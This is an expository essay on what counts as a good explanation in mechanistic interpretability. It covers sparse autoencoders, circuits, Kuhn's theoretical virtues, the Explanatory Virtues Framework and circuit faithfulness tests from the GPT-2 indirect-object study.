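# What makes a good explanation in mechanistic interpretability, and when the standards should change

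## Neural networks, their parts, and what it means to explain them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what neural networks do by describing their internal workings. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers can read every one of these numbers and still not know why the network gives a particular answer. So they propose explanations, some of which seem convincing at first but turn out to be wrong or badly incomplete. This raises two questions familiar from the philosophy of science: what should count as a good explanation here, and should the standards change when explanations that met them fail?

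### The parts of a network

A neural network is a mathematical function arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. These numbers are called activations, and they differ from input to input. Each layer multiplies its incoming activations by numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (a common one turns every negative number into zero).

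Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the other tokens it can draw on, usually the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of information from them. Blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, then work on each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer L as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

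h(L) = h(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + … + [A(L) + M(L)]

Here h(0) is the starting list for the tokens, A(k) is what the attention heads of layer k add, and M(k) is what its MLP adds. Because these terms are added together, researchers can ask what one component contributed, although each contribution also depends on earlier ones.

A list of 1,000 activations is also a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of 1,000 numbers, one for each activation. To measure how strongly the pattern is present, researchers multiply each activation by its matching number and add up the products. A single neuron is the special case in which only one number in the pattern is non-zero.

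### Features, circuits and the methods for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a sentence. The easiest case to explain would be one neuron representing one feature. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a neuron for the colour blue would be strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and turning it up or down by hand would move the output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Attention heads have the same problem, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

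The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. It proposes that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and the overlap does little harm if only a few features are present at once. Each neuron would then take part in many directions, which would make it look polysemantic.

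If that is right, the thing to look for is the directions, and the most popular tool for the search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a longer list z, most of which is zero. Its decoder multiplies each number in z by a dictionary direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

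‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry (often called a latent) will match one feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses an SAE assumes, whatever the data look like, that features are sparse and lie along directions.

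The numbers an SAE outputs have to be interpreted, and because its dictionary can have thousands or millions of entries, researchers hand much of this work to a language model. The model receives passages on which a neuron or latent is strongly active and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on held-out passages, and the score measures how closely those predictions match the actual activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, used this procedure to compare 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons. A sister model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. To check whether the SAE was only rediscovering neurons, the researchers also looked up the best-matching neuron for each latent in a random set and saw almost no resemblance in meaning. A good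 score shows that a description predicts when a unit is active, but not how the unit affects the rest of the computation.

Researchers intervene on a component to find out how it affects the output. In ablation, they remove the component's activity, for instance by setting it to zero, and see how the output changes. In patching, they replace its activity with activity recorded on another input. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If patching in one component's activity from a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer to "Rome", then that component carried some information about which landmark the sentence named.

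With enough such experiments, researchers can propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and their connections that carries out one behaviour. A well-known example uses two attention heads to continue a repeated pattern. One head marks each token with the token before it, so in a text that mentions "Mrs Okafor", "Okafor" carries the mark "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the other head finds the token with that mark and copies "Okafor" as the prediction.

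Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses of the term, including single neurons, directions, and the nodes of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues call satisfying formal definitions "elusive". Part of the confusion arises because people use "feature" for both the vehicle and the content of a representation, a distinction from the philosophy of mind that Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the information, such as a direction, and the content is what the information is about, such as positive sentiment. Barez and colleagues, for instance, use the term for the vehicle, defining a feature as a geometric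 structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour associated with it.

Claims about vehicles and claims about contents need different evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features into six levels. The lowest is that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. Higher levels include the claims that researchers have recovered the actual direction and that intervening on it changes behaviour by the route they propose. At the top level, the account must predict the internal and behavioural effects of changes that nobody used in building it. A lower-level claim can be true when the higher ones are not established. For example, a decoder may read a feature's value accurately even though the data don't determine which directions the network uses.

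### What there is to explain

Explaining a network can mean explaining at least four things: one output, a behaviour across many prompts, the role of a single component, or the network as a whole. An explanation that does well on one of these can do badly on another.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of the image will point to the label, which correctly identifies what in the picture produced the output. It does not explain why CLIP relies on labels, or what it will do with the next labelled object. Researchers found that explanation by looking inside CLIP, where some neurons respond both to images of a thing and to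 its written name, so the label can activate the same neurons as a picture of a phone.

Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction in work on circuits, between searching for the circuit behind a capability and searching for the circuit behind a single query. For a capability, researchers collect a set of prompts that exercise it and look for a minimal set of components that reproduces the network's performance on those prompts. For a single query, they trace how features influence one another to produce one prediction. A single-query explanation may correctly rest on a coincidence in the prompt, because the coincidence helped produce the output, but the same detail would be a mistake in an explanation of the capability. Conversely, a circuit that reproduces average performance over a thousand prompts may be wrong about many of the individual prompts if the errors cancel.

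The obvious way to test an explanation of a component is to check how well it predicts when the component is active, as is done with automated descriptions, and to add some test of the component's effects. The whole network is by far the hardest thing to explain. Kästner and Crook call an explanation holistic if it captures the entire functional structure of the trained model, and they distinguish this from what the wider literature calls a "global" explanation. A plot of how one input variable affects the output on average is global because it concerns the whole model, but it comes nowhere near explaining how the model works. Kästner and Crook want holistic explanations because safety depends on how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

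The standard for an explanation depends on its purpose as well as its target. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can only be interpreted at some chosen degree of precision, and that the choice depends on what one wants to do. A rough account may be enough to nudge a model's tone, but guaranteeing that a critical system will behave properly requires a much finer one. The criteria are therefore partly relative but not arbitrary, since an explanation can still fail once its target and purpose are fixed.

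### An exact record that explains almost nothing

Accuracy alone does not make an explanation good. A completely accurate account of how a network handles one input could list every multiplication and addition that leads from it to the output. For a language model with a billion weights, this comes to roughly two billion operations per token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a record the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But it would tell a person almost nothing about why the model wrote, say, "Paris", because it does not separate the steps that made the difference from those that would have come out much the same for any sentence about a city. It does not help with the next prompt either, because changing one word changes a large part of the record.

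Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe much the same puzzle. We have all of a network's weights and operations, but nobody they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. They think we lack a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules, in order of importance, are enough never to lose. Nobody has found anything like that for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that matters. They suspect that networks trained on complicated tasks are more like Go, since most of what such a network has learned comes from a complicated world. If so, we should aim to understand the learning procedure, which fits on a few pages, and the trained network may never have a short description that works.

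That is a serious worry for the whole project, and it remains unresolved. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) takes the milder view that a satisfying description isn't guaranteed, but that it is reasonable to expect a description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values. This seems right, though it sets a low bar. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file is shorter than the original, but it is not obviously easier to understand. They want compressions that help a person understand the network. They admit that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such compressions exist for the important parts of a network's behaviour, and that their existence is a conjecture.

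### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

One can ask whether an explanation is mechanistic before asking whether it is good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network, not the software around it. Suppose a chatbot multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly because its software passed them to a calculator. Mentioning the calculator may be the best possible answer to a user's question, but it explains the system, not the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count explanations that rely on reading a model's written chain of reasoning as explanations of the system.

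An ontic explanation refers to real entities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's counterexample is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. Each step leads to the next, but the explanation isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. This condition is harder to apply inside a network, because nobody can directly observe whether a direction is a real unit of the computation or a product of the method that found it. They rely on an argument from the philosophy of science: if an explanation successfully predicts the activations layer by layer and holds up under intervention, it would be a miracle if it were not at least roughly true. The argument has some force, but it makes predictive success the test of whether the entities are real, and it is weaker wherever two different explanations predict equally well.

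The causal-mechanistic condition requires an explanation to give a continuous chain from cause to effect. "The metal rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" cites a true law but fails the condition because it leaves out how heating lengthens the rod. An explanation that meets the condition is that heated atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them and so makes the rod longer.

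Falsifiability means that explanations "should yield testable predictions" (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, in the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations*). The proposal that a certain neuron "helps the network deal with meaning", sometimes by being active and sometimes by staying silent, fails this standard because no recording or ablation of the neuron could count against it.

Other researchers draw the boundary differently. Barez and colleagues ask only that the work engage with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervention. A study that ablates one direction and changes the model's behaviour would meet that standard, but it would leave unexplained most of the chain that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explained. Barez and colleagues do regard a successful intervention as much weaker evidence than an identified mechanism. Williams and colleagues note that some people use "mechanistic"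 to refer to a particular research community rather than a kind of explanation, and that in biology mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, with no single level that best fits the name. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that even the model-level condition is partly an accident, because one could study whole systems causally and the field happens to have developed around models.

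Still, their four conditions are the most explicit available, and a complete record of a network's arithmetic meets all of them. The record is about the model. It describes weights and activations, which are real entities in the model if anything is, and its causal chain has no gaps. It is even falsifiable in a thin sense, because rerunning the input could expose an error in any line. Yet it is the least illuminating explanation of all. The conditions exclude many bad explanations, but ranking the rest requires further criteria, such as simplicity and the power to predict new cases.

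## Lists of explanatory virtues and how they are justified

A complete record of a network's arithmetic meets every criterion for a mechanistic explanation but explains almost nothing, so researchers need a way to rank the explanations that meet the criteria. Philosophers of science have the same problem with theories, and many have responded by listing desirable properties. The best-known list is in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a 1973 lecture by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

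### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn wanted a theory to be accurate: its consequences should agree with existing experiments and observations. It should be consistent, internally and with other accepted theories. It should have broad scope, with consequences that reach well beyond what it was designed to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated. And it should be fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or unnoticed relationships.

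He argued that two scientists can accept all five values and still reasonably choose different theories. One reason is that the values are vague. For example, whether Copernicus's system, in which the planets circle the sun, was simpler than Ptolemy's, in which everything circles the earth, depends on how simplicity is judged. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system. But explaining just the rough pattern of the motions, such as why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, took one circle per planet in Copernicus's system and two in Ptolemy's. The number of circles mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo, although astronomers' actual work was calculating positions.

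The values also conflict. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it used fewer circles, but its moving earth was inconsistent with the physics of the day, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work by assuming a stationary central earth. Accuracy could not settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died.

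Even accuracy alone can fail to settle which of two theories is better, because each can be more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which chemists had barely attempted with the older phlogiston theory. But only the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which facts mattered more. Similarly, one explanation of a network can be better at predicting its outputs while another is better at predicting the effects of ablations.

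Critics accused Kuhn of reducing theory choice to "mob psychology". He called this a total misunderstanding, because the five criteria are the shared basis for choosing even though they don't dictate the choice. According to *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality*, a rational choice for him is one based on the values that characterise an activity. This doesn't explain why those values should lead anyone to the truth, and Sankey complains in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science* that they have no such grounding. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling the criteria "values" or "virtues". Two people can hold contradictory values without either being wrong, so these words suggest that scientists are free to pick a criterion or not.

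Philosophers also disagree about which explanatory virtues belong on the list. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) collects definitions of virtues from many authors, and some of these virtues would matter in interpretability. For example, it separates evidential accuracy, which is fit to the evidence whatever the theory says about causes, from causal adequacy, which requires that the proposed causes could plausibly produce the effects. A description that predicts when a neuron is active could do well on evidential accuracy without proposing any causes.

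### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

In May 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi published the Explanatory Virtues Framework, a list of virtues made for interpretability. It combines four traditions: Bayesian reasoning about probabilities, Kuhn's values, the physicist David Deutsch's account of good explanations, and the "nomological" view of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, on which explanations appeal to general laws.

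They call a property an explanatory virtue only if it reliably indicates that an explanation is true. Properties that researchers prize are explanatory values, which may or may not be virtues. The distinction matters because people have strong preferences about explanations. Lombrozo reports in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* that both children and adults favour simple and broad explanations, especially when they have no direct evidence about probabilities. This is good evidence that people value simplicity, but it doesn't show whether they are right to.

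The Bayesian part comes from Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, who matched the qualities people look for in explanations to expressions in probability theory. Write E for an explanation and x for the data it has to account for, made up of separate observations x₁ to xₙ. Four of the formulas, slightly simplified in notation, are:

Accuracy = P(x | E)

Precision = average of log P(x | E)

Co-explanation = log [ P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

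Unification = average of the same logarithm

Accuracy is the probability of the actual data if the explanation is true. Precision depends on the explanation alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as an expectation on the assumption that the explanation is true, so the average must be over the data the explanation predicts. Precision is high when an explanation puts most of its probability on a few outcomes. For example, "dropped objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall". A precise explanation can still be wrong, in which case its accuracy will be low.

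Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation predicts the observations together than one at a time. Suppose researchers ablate one attention head and check whether the model gets worse at continuing repeated patterns in English and in computer code. Explanation A proposes one mechanism for both tasks, with an even chance that it includes this head, so performance should drop on both tasks or on neither. Explanation B proposes two separate mechanisms, each independently having an even chance of including the head. Performance drops on both tasks, a result that has a probability of 1/2 under A and 1/4 under B. Under either explanation, a drop on each task alone has a probability of 1/2, so the product of the individual probabilities is 1/4. Co-explanation is the base-2 logarithm of the joint probability divided by this product, which is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit for A and log₂(1/4 ÷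 1/4) = 0 bits for B.

Unification is the average of the same quantity over the outcomes the explanation allows, taken before seeing the data. It is also 1 bit for A and 0 bits for B.

If an explanation predicts every observation with certainty, all the probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is zero, so these formulas give it no credit for co-explanation or unification. That seems right for the complete record of a network's arithmetic, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi mark down because it treats every input independently. But it seems wrong for a three-line algorithm that predicts every output exactly, which would also score zero despite being about as unified as an explanation can get. The formulas detect cases where observations share something that the explanation leaves open, such as whether the head belongs to the mechanism. That is only part of what people mean when they praise the theory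 of electromagnetism for unifying electricity and magnetism.

Some of Kuhn's values become narrower when Ayonrinde and Jaburi define them precisely. They define fruitfulness as P(new data | E), the probability that explanation E gives to data that nobody had when it was proposed. This is close to accuracy on a held-out test set, but Kuhn also meant that a fruitful theory leads scientists to new phenomena. Their definition of consistency covers only contradictions within the explanation. Agreement with other accepted theories could still affect the prior, the probability of an explanation given background knowledge, but the definition doesn't mention it. They give several measures of simplicity, which can rank the same explanations differently.

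The framework takes from Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that changing its details would ruin its fit to the facts. It takes from Hempel and Oppenheim the idea that explanations should appeal to laws. A law in this sense is more than a true generalisation. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" would be a coincidence even if it were true. In interpretability, the corresponding virtue is appealing to laws or principles that hold for neural networks in general.

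Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, without which an explanation is unlikely to be good. Their recommendations for research differ slightly. They call for a clearer definition of simplicity, more unified explanations, and general principles about networks because they think current methods neglect these.

### How four methods rate

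Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to rate four methods. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats each group's typical member as a stand-in for the rest. SAEs and circuits are the methods most researchers use. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a formal guarantee about the network's performance. Three of the ratings show the pattern:

| How well the method takes account of | Clustering | SAEs | Circuits | Compact proofs |
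|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal steps | poorly | partly | well | well |
| Unification | poorly | poorly | poorly | poorly |
| General laws | poorly | poorly | poorly | partly |

Their reasons are more informative than the marks. Clustering makes testable predictions, and researchers can simplify it by using fewer clusters, but it proposes no causes. SAEs get some credit for co-explanation because a single dictionary has to account for all the activations at a layer. But some entries that help reconstruct the activations have little effect on the network's output, which makes them something like free parameters, and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without much justification. Circuit research does well on falsifiability and on matching the effects of interventions. But researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and they rarely give extra credit when the explanations of two related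 tasks use the same components. The main limitation of compact proofs is that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

All of these marks are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's judgements, made with a three-level rubric rather than calculated from the formulas, so the table is best read as a summary of two informed people's opinions. The rubric covers what a method rewards, and a method can reward the right things and still produce bad explanations. For fruitfulness, a method gets the top mark if it favours explanations that predict new phenomena even on test data chosen to make them fail. It gets the middle mark if the new data come from the same source as the old, and the bottom mark if it checks only the fit to existing data. The rubric is a sensible way to make the judgements explicit, and other researchers could apply it to see whether they agree.

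### Do the virtues indicate truth?

The argument for preferring virtuous explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Explanatory virtues are reliable signs of truth.
2. Interpretability aims at true explanations.
3. So, other things being equal, researchers should prefer explanations with more of the virtues.

Premise 1 is true by definition, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a property as a virtue only if it indicates truth. They still need to show that simplicity, unification and the other properties on their list do indicate truth. They don't argue for this at length, and refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence.

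Even within the Bayesian part, the justification for precision isn't obvious. By Bayes's rule, the probability of an explanation given the data is proportional to its prior times its accuracy, and the rule has no term for precision. A precise explanation becomes more probable if its predictions come true, but before the data arrive it is, if anything, less likely to be true than a vaguer version. Precision also makes an explanation easier to test, which is a good reason to want it but not a reason to think the explanation more probable.

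Unification has a similar problem. Wojtowicz and DeDeo found that conspiracy theories tend to be unusually good at co-explanation, because they connect seemingly arbitrary facts through hidden common causes. In the Preposterous Universe podcast episode *Simon DeDeo on How Explanations Work and Why They Sometimes Fail*, DeDeo discusses how good explanatory instincts can get out of control in this way. A conspiracy theory would explain a great deal if it were true, which is part of its appeal. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, argues that this sort of conflict is systematic, and that the theory with the most theoretical virtues is often not the one that would best explain the evidence if it were true. She thinks we should choose the theory with the most virtues, but her argument still counts against treating "it would explain so much" as a virtue.

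Bueno and Shalkowski are more sceptical. They criticise metaphysicians who defend theories by pointing to their usefulness and say that scientists do the same. They examine famous cases from the history of science and conclude that such considerations don't lead to truth, and that people who credit a theory with virtues often assume that it is true in doing so. Similarly, in interpretability, someone who praises an explanation for unifying two behaviours under one mechanism assumes that the mechanism is responsible for both.

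The best reason to expect simplicity or unity to indicate truth about a trained network is that a network that does well on new inputs can't have memorised everything. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, models that learn to generalise develop internal structures that compress information about the world, and a compact explanation may be compact because it has found one of these structures. There is also some evidence of unity, since the two-head mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, whose second head is called an induction head, seems to take part in many different tasks.

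But training rewards correct predictions, and a network can often make those in an untidy way. Suppose a model forms the plurals of common nouns from something like a memorised table and those of rare nouns by a rule. The more unified explanation, that it applies one rule to all nouns, would fit most of the data but be false. Nobody knows how common such cases are in large models, and attempts to find the same representations and algorithms in many different models have had mixed results. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks trained on complicated tasks have no short description. If they are right, a very simple explanation of such a network probably leaves something out.

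Researchers could test this by building small networks whose algorithm they know in advance, collecting pairs of explanations that fit equally well, and counting how often the simpler or more unified one is correct. The result would be better evidence than the history of astronomy, though it might not carry over to language models.

A further difficulty is that an explanation can appeal to a true general law and still be wrong about how the network produces the behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that cataloguing a model's features may be like naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact, and they expect a search for laws to speed up progress. Some regularities are already known, such as scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data or computing power grows. But Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation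 to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism, and that one phenomenon can admit several incompatible idealisations.

### Truth, understanding and control

Premise 2, that interpretability aims at truth, is not quite right. We already know that the complete record of a network's arithmetic is true, so if simplicity mattered only as a sign of truth, the record's enormous complexity would not matter at all. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the record is a bad explanation because it fails on simplicity. I think they are right about the record, which means that simplicity must matter for another reason: a person can grasp and use a simple explanation.

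They mention a possible further virtue, local decodability, which means that someone can look up one part of an explanation without working through the whole. This also makes an explanation easier to use, but it is hard to see how it makes the explanation more likely to be true.

Another objection to premise 2 is that many researchers want control more than truth. Sharkey and colleagues present understanding mechanisms as a means to further goals, and Kästner and Crook want it for the sake of safety. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a science meant to understand and predict networks, and possibly to steer them. Truth and control usually go together, since a false explanation of a model is a poor guide to what it will do on untried inputs. But an engineer who only needs to stop a model from using a certain phrase may be content with a crude account that works, and a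 truer one might not help any more. The premise is more defensible if it says that interpretability aims at truths people can understand and use. But then some of the virtues must be justified by how they help people understand or use explanations, and the argument from truth covers only the others.

### Who sets the weights?

The argument's conclusion applies only when other things are equal, and they seldom are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that can't be improved on one virtue without getting worse on another. This eliminates explanations that are, for example, both less accurate and more complicated than a rival, but it gives no way to choose between those that remain.

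The philosopher Samir Okasha has argued that the problem is worse than Kuhn thought. He applies a voting theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of seemingly reasonable conditions. Okasha puts virtues in the place of voters. Suppose three explanations are ranked, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for simplicity, and C, A, B for fruitfulness. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two virtues out of three, so counting virtues gives no winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies to Okasha on Kuhn's behalf, relying on the subjective elements that Kuhn had always said were part of the choice.

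Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and one way around it is to use numbers that share a unit. The logarithm of accuracy and the length of an explanation can both be measured in bits, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* goes further by reducing the quality of an explanation to faithfulness and complexity and treating the search for a good one as constrained optimisation. That makes the choice much clearer, but it leaves out whatever the two measures don't capture. The full list of virtues can't be put into a common unit, because consistency is a yes-or-no matter, the appeal to laws has no formula, and nobody can calculate fruitfulness until the new data arrive.

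Sankey thinks the norms of science are reliable means of arriving at truth, but accepts that scientists still need judgement to decide which norms matter in a given case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly let researchers weigh the virtues according to their purposes. This is reasonable as long as researchers state their purpose before they compare explanations. Otherwise they can too easily give the most weight to the virtues on which their own explanation does best.

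### Why being mechanistic is not enough

Dropping the virtues because of these doubts would leave only the requirement that an explanation show how the network works. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that this requirement can't separate good explanations from bad ones. She criticises a movement in the philosophy of biology whose members hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing organised parts and how they interact.

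Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between cells, when neurotransmitters from elsewhere reach it. In the textbook explanation, the chemicals bind to receptors, channels open, sodium rushes in, and a cascade of further openings travels along the cell until it releases neurotransmitters at the far end. Franklin-Hall then constructs three bad explanations that also describe organised parts changing in regular ways:

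- One includes a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies binding but has no effect on what follows. It mistakes a correlation for a cause.
- Another divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The causes are real, but the parts are arbitrary.
- The last describes every atom, which is far too much detail.

All three have counterparts in a neural network. A direction may track the right answer even though the network never uses it. Someone could divide a language model into four blocks of consecutive layers and report that each block changes the input to the next. The complete record of the network's arithmetic corresponds to the atoms.

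Philosophers have proposed tests for good parts, and Franklin-Hall finds that the quarter-cells pass them. Scientists can detect a quarter-cell's properties with many different instruments, and can change what the cell does by manipulating it. It exists in healthy cells, and the properties that matter for the signal are as stable as the behaviour of the whole. Requiring the most stable parts possible would rule it out, but would also rule out proteins and membranes and leave only fundamental physics. The quarter-cell also passes the philosopher Carl Craver's more sophisticated test, which requires that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and that setting off the behaviour of the whole can change the part. Franklin-Hall points out that simply accepting whatever parts competent scientists use gives up on explaining what makes their choices good.

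The same tests fail in the same way on the four blocks of layers, because ablating a block changes the model's output and changing the prompt changes the block's activity. The four-block account even meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a mechanistic explanation, since it concerns the model, refers to real components, gives an unbroken causal chain and makes predictions that could fail.

Franklin-Hall concludes only that the mechanistic approach is "a story half-told", not that it is mistaken, and the virtues supply some of what is missing. The four-block account is very easy to vary, because five blocks would work just as well, and it predicts nothing new about which tasks will suffer if someone damages a particular head. These seem like the right reasons to reject it, whether or not simplicity is a sign of truth. Real cases are harder to judge, such as when a larger SAE trained on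 the same activations splits one dictionary entry into several. Both sets of entries may be somewhat useful, and it is far from clear which of them, if either, divides the network into its real parts.

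## Faithfulness to the network's own computation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation the network actually performs. An explanation can be simple, unified and hard to vary without being faithful. Researchers use the word for at least three kinds of match, and much confusion comes from measuring one kind but claiming another.

An explanation can match a network's outputs, the effects of interventions, or the internal steps, and each is harder to match than the one before. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first adds a and b and then adds c. This proposal predicts the right sums, but so does the proposal that the network adds b and c first. An intervention can distinguish them. If some component holds a + b, then patching its activity from a run on 5, 1, 9 into a run on 2, 3, 4 should change the answer from 9 to 10, because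 6 replaces 5. If the component held b + c instead, the answer would be 12. Predicting the patched answer correctly still doesn't establish the internal steps, because a patch can produce 10 even when the network normally passes the sum along by another route, and an explanation can locate the sum correctly but be wrong about how the network computes it.

A human reader may find an explanation plausible even when it doesn't match the network's computation. For example, "It adds the units, carries the one and then adds the tens" sounds right because many of us learned addition that way, but that isn't evidence that the network does the same. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that some plausible explanations are "complete confabulations" that correspond to nothing in the model. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible because it contains steps that a sensible person would not have designed.

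Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, accept the view that any interpretation is an approximation that misses some aspects of the behaviour. Anyone who calls an explanation faithful therefore has to say what it is faithful to and how closely.

### Three tests for a circuit

The best-known tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and the name movers attend to the remaining name and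 copy it to the output.

They scored the circuit using logits, the numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. F is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong name, averaged over many sentences. F(M) was 3.56 for the whole model M, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. They ran the circuit C by itself by replacing the activity of the heads outside it with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This keeps information about grammar but removes which name is repeated.

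Their three criteria are as follows, where K is a set of components that the researchers remove and "\" means "without":

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.

A circuit C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the other components such that removing v along with K gives a very different score F from removing K alone, meaning that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

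Faithfulness in this narrow sense only compares the circuit's performance on the task with the model's. Completeness requires that disabling the same components affect the circuit and the model similarly. Minimality requires every component to make a difference in at least some circumstances.

A model with two redundant heads shows why faithfulness, the first criterion, isn't enough. Suppose either head A or head B is sufficient for the model to succeed, and let F be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The circuit {A} and the model both score 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. With A removed from both, the model still has B and scores 1, but the circuit is empty and scores 0. The incompleteness is |0 − 1| = 1, the maximum. The circuit {A, B} is complete because it scores the same as the model whether one removes A, B or both.

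The same example explains the odd form of the minimality test. Removing A from {A, B} changes nothing, so a test that removed only A would wrongly count it as unnecessary. But if B is already gone, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0. A third head that did nothing would fail the test for every choice of K.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and included eight of them in the circuit. They also found two heads that lower the score of the correct name. A faithful account of this model has to include those two heads, even though nobody writing an algorithm for the task would add a step that works against the answer.

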